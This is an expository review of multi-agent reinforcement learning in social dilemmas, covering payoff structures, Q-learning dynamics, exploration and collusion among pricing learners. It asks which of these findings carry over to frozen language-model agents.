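# Learning-Dynamics and Incentive-Structure Findings in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and Which Apply to Language Agents

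## Social dilemmas, learning agents and language agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Much of the field concerns social dilemmas, such as overfishing, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Over the past decade, researchers have put learning agents into small simulated worlds with such dilemmas and recorded when the agents cooperate, fight or exhaust shared resources.

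Language models have recently begun to play the same games. Unlike the earlier players, they usually keep the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds to text) throughout a game. Whether the older results hold for language models depends on what produced those results, and judging that requires some background on the games and both kinds of agent.

### Four payoffs, two reasons to defect

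The smallest social dilemma has two players who choose once, at the same time, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Four numbers describe it. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. When only one of them defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

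- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the only one who cooperates.
- 2R > T + S. Without this, two players who took turns exploiting each other would do at least as well as two steady cooperators.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition supplies the motive to defect. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by not being exploited. Both terms refer only to payoff differences, not to what anyone feels, as in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations. Leibo and colleagues give three standard examples. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

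| Game | C against C | C against D | D against C | D against D | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields more than cooperating whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). In the Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate should cooperate too, and the only reason to defect is doubt about the other player. In Chicken, by contrast, the reason to defect is to exploit a player who cooperates, and it is better to cooperate against a defector.

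Small changes in the payoffs can turn one game into another. For example, raising S in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0 to 1.5 removes fear but leaves the temptation unchanged, which turns the game into a version of Chicken. Experimenters who change the incentives therefore have to specify which incentives they changed.

### From single choices to policies

A fishing crew cooperates, or fails to, over a season of decisions about where to go and how much to catch. The usual model for this is a Markov game. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the positions of all the players and the apples they are collecting. All players act at once, and each receives its own reward. The current state and the combined actions determine the next state, often with some chance involved. Players commonly see only the part of the world around them. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions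 based on what it sees. The two-by-two games above are Markov games with a single state.

A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played out in such a world, where cooperation is a property of a whole policy. To test whether a world qualifies, Leibo and colleagues measure some behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and set two cut-offs. They class policies below the lower cut-off as cooperating, policies above the higher one as defecting, and policies in between as neither. They then run cooperating and defecting policies in every pairing and average the returns to estimate R, P, S and T. If the estimates satisfy the four conditions, the world is a sequential social dilemma. Two quite different worlds can produce the same four numbers, and the numbers do not measure how hard each policy is to learn.

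With more than two players, a payoff matrix becomes unwieldy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram instead. The horizontal axis shows ℓ, the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows a player's return from cooperating, R_c(ℓ + 1), where the added 1 counts the player itself, and the other shows its return from defecting, R_d(ℓ). The game has fear if the defection curve is higher at the left end, where few others cooperate, and greed if it is higher at the right end, where nearly everyone does.

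Two widely used gridworlds, environments laid out on a grid of squares, illustrate this. In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while somebody keeps a separate river free of waste, and cleaning earns no reward. In Commons Harvest, picked apples grow back faster when more apples hang nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents Schelling diagrams for both. Clean Up involves greed, because once at least three players clean, apples grow and any further player does better by staying in the orchard. Commons Harvest involves fear, because a player does better by holding back only as long as everyone else does, and by joining in when some of the others are stripping the patches. In the open version of the map, a single defector badly hurts everyone.

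The diagrams also indicate how much coordination a group needs. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the minimum viable coalition as the smallest number of cooperators at which each does better than if everyone defected. In Clean Up, this number is about three.

Unlike the payoffs of a two-by-two game, a gridworld's payoff curves can't be read off its rules, so researchers have to estimate them using trained policies. Hughes and colleagues obtained their policies by altering the environment, for example by removing some agents' ability to clean. In SocialJax, the cooperators are agents trained on a shared reward and the defectors are agents trained on their own individual rewards. The estimated payoffs therefore depend partly on what the agents learned, and badly trained agents would give a misleading picture of the incentives. This is probably a minor worry when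 the agents are well trained.

### How a Q-learner learns

The agents of the 2017 study use Q-learning, a method that Sutton and Barto's textbook, in its section *Q-learning*, credits to Watkins (1989). For every state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move it corrects the estimate:

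Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest estimate for any action a′ available there. The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the agent closes in each update. The discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get.

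Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the agent's estimate for defecting is 10. It defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and receives 4, and its best estimate for the next state is also 10. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, which is 3 above the current estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.1 × 3 to 10.3. With α = 0.5 it would rise to 11.5. A higher learning rate gives more weight to the latest experience and less to earlier ones. Leibo and colleagues used a default discount of γ = 0.99 per step, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

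An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better. The common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one it currently rates highest. In the 2017 experiments, ε fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.1. The agents had eight actions, so a random pick was the highest-rated action one time in eight. Even at ε = 0.1, they therefore took a different action on almost 9% of steps.

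The simplest setting is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between Q-learners who remember only the previous round, which Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. Each player stores eight Q-values, one for each combination of the four possible previous outcomes and two actions. Meylahn and Schäfer treat the payoffs T, R, P and S as parameters of the environment, and the discount factor, exploration rate ε and learning rate α as parameters of the algorithm.

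A gridworld has far too many states for a table, so Leibo and colleagues had a small neural network estimate Q from an image of the agent's surroundings. The agent learns by changing the network's weights. Hughes and colleagues and the SocialJax team mostly used algorithms with different update rules, but rewards still change behaviour by changing the weights.

The 2017 agents are also independent learners. Each applies the rule to its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues call this a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about what another is learning. As the other agents learn, each agent's environment keeps changing, a problem known as non-stationarity. The textbook's guarantee that the estimates converge on the right values applies to a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, so it no longer holds when a second agent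 is also learning.

### A language model as a player

A frozen language agent is a language model that chooses actions while its weights stay fixed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup. Six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever they have kept. Each round, a program builds a prompt with the rules, a full record of each player's contributions, and a request for a contribution. The program then reads the model's move from the last line of its text reply. The prompt does not give the running total, so a model that needs it has to add it up from the record.

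In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), two models play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the program cannot parse a reply after one retry, it records a defection, so the data do not distinguish unreadable replies from chosen defections. The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) state that there will be ten rounds and give the current round number. In *CoopEval* (2026), players are instead told that there is an 80 per cent chance of another round. This probability acts as a discount factor, because a payoff three rounds away has about an even chance of being reached. Unlike a Q-learner's discount factor, which is a setting of the algorithm, it is a rule of the game stated in the prompt.

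Some agents also carry notes from one trial to the next. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), language models played versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules over five trials of up to 400 steps. At each step, the model returns one structured reply containing an action and, optionally, one edit to its notes. After each trial, it condenses the notes into a short list of lessons. In the next trial, it receives this list, a summary of earlier trials, and the program's record of what it has found out about the rules. None of this changes the model's weights. A frozen agent can learn from experience only through text in its prompt, though it can learn a good deal that way.

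Q-learners and language agents also differ in how they find out the payoffs and in what they aim for. A Q-learner finds out the payoffs by receiving them, whereas a language agent can usually read them before its first move. A Q-learner's only aim is its reward, because its update rule contains nothing else. A language agent's aim depends on its earlier training and on the wording of the prompt, so payoffs stated in a prompt are incentives only if the model treats them that way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to maximise its total points, while the standard prompt of Huynh and colleagues describes the payoffs without stating the player's goal.

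### Forty million steps and ten rounds

Learning agents also get far more practice than language agents. Leibo and colleagues trained theirs for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. That is modest by current standards, since SocialJax can run a billion steps of a simple game in under three hours. Many language-model experiments last between five and twenty rounds. CoopEval's 80 per cent rule gives five on average, and *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on repeated games as "typically no more than 10 rounds".

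Some runs are longer: *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* has 100 rounds, Liu and colleagues go up to 500, and an OpenSocialJax agent can make 2,000 moves, which is still one twenty-thousandth of the 2017 figure. A model in a long game doesn't always see a long history. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the model could see and never showed it more than 80.

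The raw ratio overstates the contrast somewhat. A step in a gridworld may be only a left turn, while a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a complete decision to cooperate or defect, so episodes are perhaps the better unit to compare with rounds. The count also leaves out everything a language model learned before the game began, which will often include plenty of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a process that takes thousands of episodes in a Q-learner cannot happen in ten rounds, and a frozen model has no α or ε to carry it out.

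The common view is that results about incentives carry over from reinforcement learners to frozen language agents and results about learning do not, because both kinds of agent can face the same payoffs but cannot share an update rule. This view assumes that language models respond to payoffs roughly as reward-driven learners do, and that nothing that happens inside a prompt resembles learning closely enough to matter.

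## Telling effects of learning from effects of the game

Suppose two reinforcement learners settle into mutual defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs may have made this the best they could do, or other learners might have ended up cooperating under the same payoffs. A single experiment has only one game and one kind of learner, so it can't show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers need further runs that change either the game or the learner and keep the other the same.

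### Changing one side at a time

A learning-dynamics finding is a result that changes when an experimenter keeps the game the same but changes the learning rule or its settings, for instance by doubling the learning rate or replacing Q-learning with another algorithm. An incentive-structure finding is a result that changes when the experimenter keeps the learning rule the same but changes the game's payoffs, resources or number of players, for instance by making apples grow back more slowly.

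The Q-learning study by Meylahn and Schäfer separates the parameters of the environment from those of the algorithm. With T fixed at 1 and S at 0, they combined 380 pairs of values for R and P with 36 settings of the learner, for a total of 13,680 cases. Readers can therefore compare 36 learners in the same game or follow one learner through 380 games. Gridworld studies try far fewer settings because their agents take much longer to train. A study that trains one algorithm in several versions of a game shows that incentives matter for that algorithm, but not whether another would respond the same way.

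A result can also change in both comparisons, which makes it both kinds of finding. It is then useful to measure how much the outcome changes as the learner and the game each vary over a realistic range. There may be no single measure of either effect, since changing the learner can matter a great deal under some payoffs and not at all under others.

### The same payoffs, with and without an end

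In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, greed (T − R) is 2 and fear (P − S) is 1. Because both are positive, defecting is better in a single round whatever the other player does.

Now suppose the game repeats forever, and each player values a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. Suppose also that both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. A player facing this strategy can compare two plans.

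- Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ), because every later round pays 1.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 2/4 = 0.5. *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (2025) uses these payoffs and gives the same threshold. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once the other player has switched to it, cooperating earns 0 a round instead of 1.

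Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not inevitable, because if both players always defect, neither gains by changing course alone, however much they value the future. The threshold also leaves out S, and therefore fear, though fear seems to matter in practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. People cooperated less in the first round when either greed or fear was larger relative to R − P. The effect of fear makes sense if they were unsure what the other player would do, because a cooperator gets S if the other player defects.

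The prediction changes when the players know which round is last. In round ten of ten, no later rounds remain to be affected, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating then and defect in that round too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so they defect from round one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a two-step case from David Hume. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days. The farmer whose corn ripens first has no reason to return any help once his own harvest is in. The other farmer foresees this and never helps him, and both lose their harvests.

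Backward induction assumes that each player expects the other to reason the same way, even after seeing the other cooperate for several rounds. In repeated games with a known end, people often cooperate much more in the first round than in the last. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) drops a different assumption, that a player can decide about each round separately. If a player follows grim trigger with the same probability in every round, it can't defect only at the end, because cooperating less in the last round means cooperating less in all the earlier ones. Full cooperation is then possible even with a known end, provided the game is long enough for the later losses of R − P per round to outweigh the one-off gain of T − R.

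Under the usual assumptions, the 0.5 threshold and the prediction for games with a known end hold for any player that maximises its own total payoff. These results don't show whether a particular learner will ever come to cooperate.

But grim trigger works badly for Q-learners that remember only the last round and never stop exploring, because one random defection sets off the punishment and the pair then spends most of its time in mutual defection. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore count it as an uncooperative strategy. The only stable form of cooperation they identify in theory is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, two such players defect together once and then go back to cooperating.

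Meylahn and Schäfer ask when this pattern is harder to disrupt than permanent mutual defection. With exploration close to zero, their formula gives the condition

δ > (greed + fear)/(R − P),

which for these payoffs is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. No discount factor can be that high. A short calculation shows why. Exploiting a player who uses win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 now and costs 2 in the next round, and any discounting at all makes that a good trade. Fear enters the formula because it is what a lone cooperator loses against a defector, and this loss helps to hold mutual defection in place. So for a payoff-maximiser who can threaten permanent punishment the threshold is 0.5, and for these learners the same game has no threshold that they could reach. The formula is an approximation that ignores some of the learning process, but it predicts fairly well when mutual defection dominates in the simulations.

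Raising R to 4.5 makes cooperation far more attractive, and the result then depends on the learners' settings. The formula gives a threshold for δ of about 0.54 when the exploration rate is 0.1, and about 0.71 when it is 0.2. Two learners with δ = 0.65 should therefore mostly cooperate at the lower rate and mostly defect at the higher one. With R = 3, the formula predicts defection at both rates, so an experimenter who tested only the original payoffs could easily conclude that exploration is irrelevant.

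The effect of an incentive can depend on learning in people too. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent increases first-round cooperation from about 49 to 62 per cent in the first repeated game people play, and from about 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. These are fitted values from regressions across many studies, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference is large. The change in incentive was the same in both games, so people apparently needed practice to respond to it fully.

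### Settings that are hard to place

Payoffs are clearly a property of the game, and the learning rate of the learner. Several other quantities are harder to classify as one or the other, and researchers disagree about some of them.

The discount factor is the hardest parameter to classify as part of the learning algorithm or part of the game. Meylahn and Schäfer list it with the algorithm's parameters, although it also appears in the sum of rewards that their players maximise. Guo and colleagues include it in the formal definition of the game in OpenSocialJax. Leibo and colleagues treat it both ways. They use it to calculate the payoffs R, P, S and T, so changing it could in principle remove the dilemma, but in a later experiment in the same paper they vary it as a property of the agents.

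The confusion arises partly because economists and reinforcement-learning researchers treat the discount factor differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that economists usually treat it as part of a person's preferences, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers often tune it like any other setting, because it also keeps infinite sums finite and makes the calculations converge. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) relates discounting to a constant risk at each step that the rewards will stop. Economists who run experiments with people rely on much the same equivalence. They can't set anyone's patience, so they end the game at random and tell participants the odds of it ending. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) likewise interprets the discount factor as the probability that the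 interaction continues.

It seems best to attribute the weight given to future rounds according to whether the rules or the learner's algorithm sets it. A chance of another round is part of the game if it is written into the rules, while a discount factor in an update rule is part of the learner, because two players of the same game can have different ones. Both may well apply to the same agent. A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99, in a game with an 80 per cent chance of another round, in effect values a point in the next round at 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, of a point now. A frozen language model has no update rule with a discount factor, though its earlier training may have left it more or less inclined to give up points now for points later.

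The definition above treats the number of players as a feature of the game, but it also affects learning, because each additional learner is another changing part of everyone else's environment. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) shows that enough exploration brings Q-learners to a unique equilibrium in any game, and that the amount needed depends on the number of players. A group of learners may therefore behave differently from a pair even if nobody's reasons to cooperate have changed.

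*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating these effects. Its agents sit on a network and play the same two-player game with each neighbour. Learning is certain to settle if every agent's exploration rate exceeds the product of two numbers, one that depends on the payoffs and one that depends on the pattern of connections. In a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the connection number is 2 however long the ring is. If everyone plays everyone, it is the number of players minus one, so 199 for a group of 200. Learning may also settle with less exploration, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Earlier work had found that learning could fail to settle with as few as five agents when exploration was low, but Leonte and colleagues saw it settle with 200 in sparse networks. The number of neighbours each agent has seems to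 matter more here than the total number of agents.

To find out why larger groups cooperate less, an experimenter could add players while keeping each player's payoffs and number of partners fixed. If cooperation still falls, the incentives are probably not the cause.

Leibo and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both include what agents can observe in their formal definitions of the game. This makes sense because a player who can't see a defection can't punish it, so hiding moves can remove the threat that sustains cooperation even when the payoffs stay the same. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of economic models, lists the information available to players among the main things that determine how much cooperation a large group can support.

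A memory limit, however, can come from either the game or the agent. An agent that acts only on the last round may be in a game that shows it nothing else, or it may have a full record and use only the last entry, and it would play the same way in both cases. With language models the experimenter can usually tell which it is, because a program decides how many past rounds go into the prompt. Shortening that record changes what the game lets the agent observe. If the prompt contains the whole record and the model ignores most of it, the limit is in the model.

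Some strategies are also harder to carry out than others, which a payoff table doesn't show. Leibo and colleagues found Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in two gridworlds, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack. In the apple world, defecting takes skill because an agent has to hit a moving rival with a beam, while an agent can cooperate by simply collecting apples. In the hunting world, cooperating takes skill because two wolves have to reach the prey together. The difficulty comes from the rules of the world, but how much it matters depends on the agent. The study varies both the worlds and the size of the agents' neural networks. A language model may face different obstacles. If a program turns a command such as "clean the river" into individual steps, much of the difficulty disappears.

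The two definitions can still be useful, but "the agents" and "the game" must be specified precisely before anyone can say which of them an experiment changed.

### The transfer argument

The common view is that only findings about incentives carry over to frozen language agents. Its supporters tend not to state their reasoning, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. Frozen language agents do not update their weights from play.
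2. Learning-dynamics findings arise only from such updates.
3. Incentive-structure findings hold for any agent that responds to payoffs.
4. Language agents respond to payoffs.

It follows that only incentive-structure findings apply to frozen language agents. The two claims about weight updates imply that learning effects don't apply, and the two claims about payoffs independently imply that incentive effects do. If language agents turned out to ignore payoffs, for example, there would be no support for applying the incentive findings to them, but learning effects would be no more likely to apply than before.

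Frozen agents, by definition, do not update their weights during a game. Rawat similarly divides reinforcement learning into a training phase, when the agent's parameters change, and an execution phase, when they stay fixed. AlphaGo's parameters were fixed when it played Lee Sedol, but Rawat also describes a hotel pricing system that kept updating its Q-values during live operation. For language agents, the doubt is about what happens between games. The premise would poorly describe deployed agents if developers regularly retrained models on records of the models' own play, or if users copied whichever models and prompts earned the most. Evidence that either practice measurably affects cooperation would count against applying the argument beyond a single game.

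The claim that learning effects need weight updates is much less secure. It would be false if the history in a frozen model's prompt made its play change during a game the way a learner's does. A good test would keep the model and the payoffs fixed and change only the record of earlier rounds, by shortening, reordering or replacing it. If cooperation then rose or fell as it does when experimenters change a learner's memory or learning rate, something in the prompt would be having the same effect on play as a weight update.

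This premise also has a gap that can be shown without experiments on language models. Under the test above, exploration counts as part of the learner, but a random move is not an update. A Q-learner that explores with fixed estimates would still occasionally defect by accident, and under grim trigger one defection is enough to end cooperation. Language models can also defect by accident because they usually choose their words partly at random, and some experiments also record unreadable replies as defections. At least some effects of exploration could therefore appear in an agent that never learns.

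Whether incentive findings hold for every agent that responds to payoffs depends on what "responds" means. If it means maximising total payoff with full knowledge of the game, the claim is nearly true by definition, but few real agents qualify. If it means only that payoffs have some influence on behaviour, the worked example already casts doubt on the claim, because Q-learners respond to payoffs but their threshold is far from 0.5. The clearest refutation would be a change in payoffs or resources that makes reinforcement learners cooperate more and language agents cooperate less. Weaker evidence against it would be an incentive that affects agents only after long practice, as the chance of another round largely did with people, because a language agent that plays once may never get that practice.

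The last premise, that language agents respond to payoffs, is the easiest to test directly, because an experimenter can vary the payoffs and the wording separately. The premise would be doubtful if models played the same way whatever the payoffs were, or if a new cover story changed their play more than a large change in greed or fear did. Another test is to multiply every payoff by ten, which leaves the game strategically the same. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that such rescaling had no significant effect on people. A language model that cooperated less after rescaling would be reacting to the size of the numbers rather than to the incentives.

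## Non-stationarity, exploration and learning rates

Whether an agent with fixed weights could show a learning effect depends on which part of the learning process causes it. Two Q-learners can switch from cooperation to defection even when the payoffs stay the same, because each is adapting to the other, because they sometimes act at random, or because each update is large. These causes often occur together, and separating them takes many runs.

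The best-controlled evidence comes from matrix games and simulated pricing rather than gridworlds, because researchers can run a Q-learner with one round of memory for hundreds of millions of rounds under many settings. This isn't practical with gridworld agents. In the pricing simulations, two firms repeatedly choose a price, and the firm with the lower price serves the whole market. Undercutting the other firm counts as defecting, and keeping the price high counts as cooperating. When both firms keep prices high, economists call it collusion because customers pay more.

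### Learning against another learner

Q-learning's convergence guarantee for a single agent assumes that an action has the same average consequences throughout training. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p per round on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p. If p stays at 0.5, the averages are 1.5 and 3, and a learner can estimate them by averaging its payoffs over enough rounds. If the opponent is also learning, p changes, and the learner's estimates reflect the opponent's earlier play.

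Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran Q-learners against other Q-learners and against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had more difficulty against another Q-learner, although the payoffs were the same. Learners with longer records of past moves and longer exploration did best. The comparison doesn't fully isolate non-stationarity, because tit-for-tat, unlike an untrained learner, also rewards cooperation from the start.

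*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) follows the process step by step. Its two learners play the game above with no memory of earlier rounds, a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8. They explore using a Boltzmann rule, which picks the action with the higher estimate more often when the gap between the estimates is larger.

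In one run, both players start by cooperating about half the time. Both soon learn that defecting yields more reward, and player B, which learns this slightly sooner, almost stops cooperating. Against B, player A's correct values, including discounted future rewards, are 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Because the gap is so small, A still cooperates in about 27 per cent of rounds, which makes B's correct values about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting. B nearly always defects, so its estimate for defecting soon reaches 10.4, while its estimate for cooperating changes only when B cooperates and lags far behind the correct value.

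Once that estimate catches up, after roughly 70,000 rounds, B begins to cooperate more. This raises the value of both of A's actions, but A's estimate for defecting rises faster because A defects more often. A therefore almost stops cooperating. The players have swapped roles, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With a discount factor below about 0.75, they instead settle, each cooperating in about 23 per cent of rounds.

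In another run, one player starts by cooperating 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. They then cooperate almost without exception for about two million rounds before cooperation collapses, so an experiment stopped after a million rounds would have appeared to show stable cooperation. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to each player, and a single defection would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But a player can learn this only by defecting, and the Boltzmann rule picks defection about once in 22,000 rounds when the player's estimate for defection is 10 below its estimate for cooperation.

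Both effects require learners to keep their estimates from round to round and update only the one for the action they took. Goll and colleagues show this by comparing their learners with earlier mathematical models, which in effect update every estimate at every step. In those models, the players settle within a few hundred steps and the cycles disappear.

Another remedy is to have a learner anticipate the other's learning, as in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA) (Foerster, Chen et al., 2018). An ordinary gradient learner changes its policy parameters θ₁ to raise its own return, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent's parameters θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA learner instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step it expects the opponent to take next. Since that step depends partly on θ₁, the learner also takes into account how its own policy will change the opponent's. In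 the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that reciprocates cooperation and punishes defection pushes the opponent's next step towards cooperation. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat and cooperated, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended in mutual defection.

Ordinary Q-learners can't settle on tit-for-tat. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, point out that the best reply to it is either always to cooperate or always to defect, depending on the discount factor, so a learner that faces tit-for-tat stops playing it. LOLA therefore changed which strategies learning could sustain, without changing the payoffs. The method needs an opponent that learns from play, and a model of how that opponent learns. If the opponent's parameters are fixed, Δθ₂ is zero and LOLA reduces to ordinary learning. Researchers have since tried opponent-aware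 training on language models.

### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

The effect of exploration on cooperation depends partly on whether the learner can respond to the last round.

A learner with no memory can't punish a defection, so its opponent always does better by defecting. Yet memoryless learners sometimes cooperate for long periods. Geng and colleagues analyse a one-shot game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Q-learners that start with optimistic estimates can cooperate more often than they defect, provided that

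ε < 1 − √(c/b).

For b = 5 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.55. Below this limit, the learners can come to value the two actions equally, although defecting is always worth more, and they explore too little to correct the error. Above it, this kind of cooperation disappears.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, find that even very rare exploration eventually ends such cooperation. Without exploration, two memoryless pricing learners can stay forever at any price that both happen to charge. Only the competitive price survives in the long run when exploration is rare but continuing, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma only mutual defection does. Reaching these outcomes can take extremely long, and the time rises steeply with the discount factor.

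The delay comes from the way Q-learning updates its estimate after a failed experiment. Suppose a firm earns 10 a round at a high price and uses a discount factor of 0.9, so its estimate for that price is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. It tries a low price, for which its estimate is 40, and earns only 2. Charging the low price permanently would be worth 20, but the update adds the discounted value of the firm's best action, so it moves the estimate towards 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate rises from 40 to 47.8. When the firms later undercut each other down to this price, both earn less than they had estimated and go back to higher prices.

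Exploration therefore both starts and interrupts the undercutting. Xu and Zhao tested this by preventing at least one firm from trying prices that would lower its profit, and the firms then reached the competitive price much sooner.

### Accidents, fluctuations and entrenched defection

Learners that remember the last round can make cooperation worthwhile for each other. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that such learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that restores cooperation after mutual defection. The proof assumes self-play, which here means that both players use and update the same table of estimates.

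It is easiest to follow without exploration. Take the payoffs above but with R = 4.5, a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1. At first the table favours defecting after every outcome. For example, its estimates after mutual defection are 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Both are optimistic, because permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Each further round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting and leaves the estimate for cooperating unchanged. After 27 rounds, the estimate for defecting drops below 3.

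Both players now cooperate at the same moment, because they share the table. Defecting still has the higher estimate after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If the starting estimates are in the right range, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation eventually falls below the one for cooperating, and from then on the players cooperate in every round. One player never cooperates while the other defects, so neither receives S, and fear has no effect.

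Learners that explore still reach cooperation with high probability if the exploration rate ε and the learning rate are small enough. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of the two rates. Cooperation was more common when both were low. No run reached it at ε = 0.2, because accidental defections were so frequent that win-stay, lose-shift was no longer a stable policy.

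The shared table is a strong assumption, since two companies are unlikely to share a single learner. In *Intrinsic Fluctuations of Reinforcement Learning Promote Cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) gave each player its own table. Each learner updates from a limited sample of rounds, so its estimates fluctuate even when neither player's policy is changing. These fluctuations roughly doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80 per cent. Low exploration, a small learning rate and a high discount factor also increased cooperation. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the players in that study keep switching between strategies but mostly play win-stay, lose-shift.

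Fluctuations can push learners out of defection or out of cooperation, so they help cooperation only when it is harder to leave than defection. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues study this in a one-shot Stag Hunt with self-play, varying how many rounds a learner collects before each update. Fluctuations shrink with the square root of that number, and learners that started from defection escaped sooner when they updated from fewer rounds. With rare exploration, the pair spends more time cooperating than defecting if R + S > T + P.

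That condition means greed and fear sum to less than zero. In the Stag Hunt described at the start (greed −1, fear 1), they sum to zero, so fluctuations would favour neither outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma both are positive, so fluctuations alone can't favour cooperation in the one-shot game. Barfuss and Meylahn's players could benefit from fluctuations because they remembered the last round.

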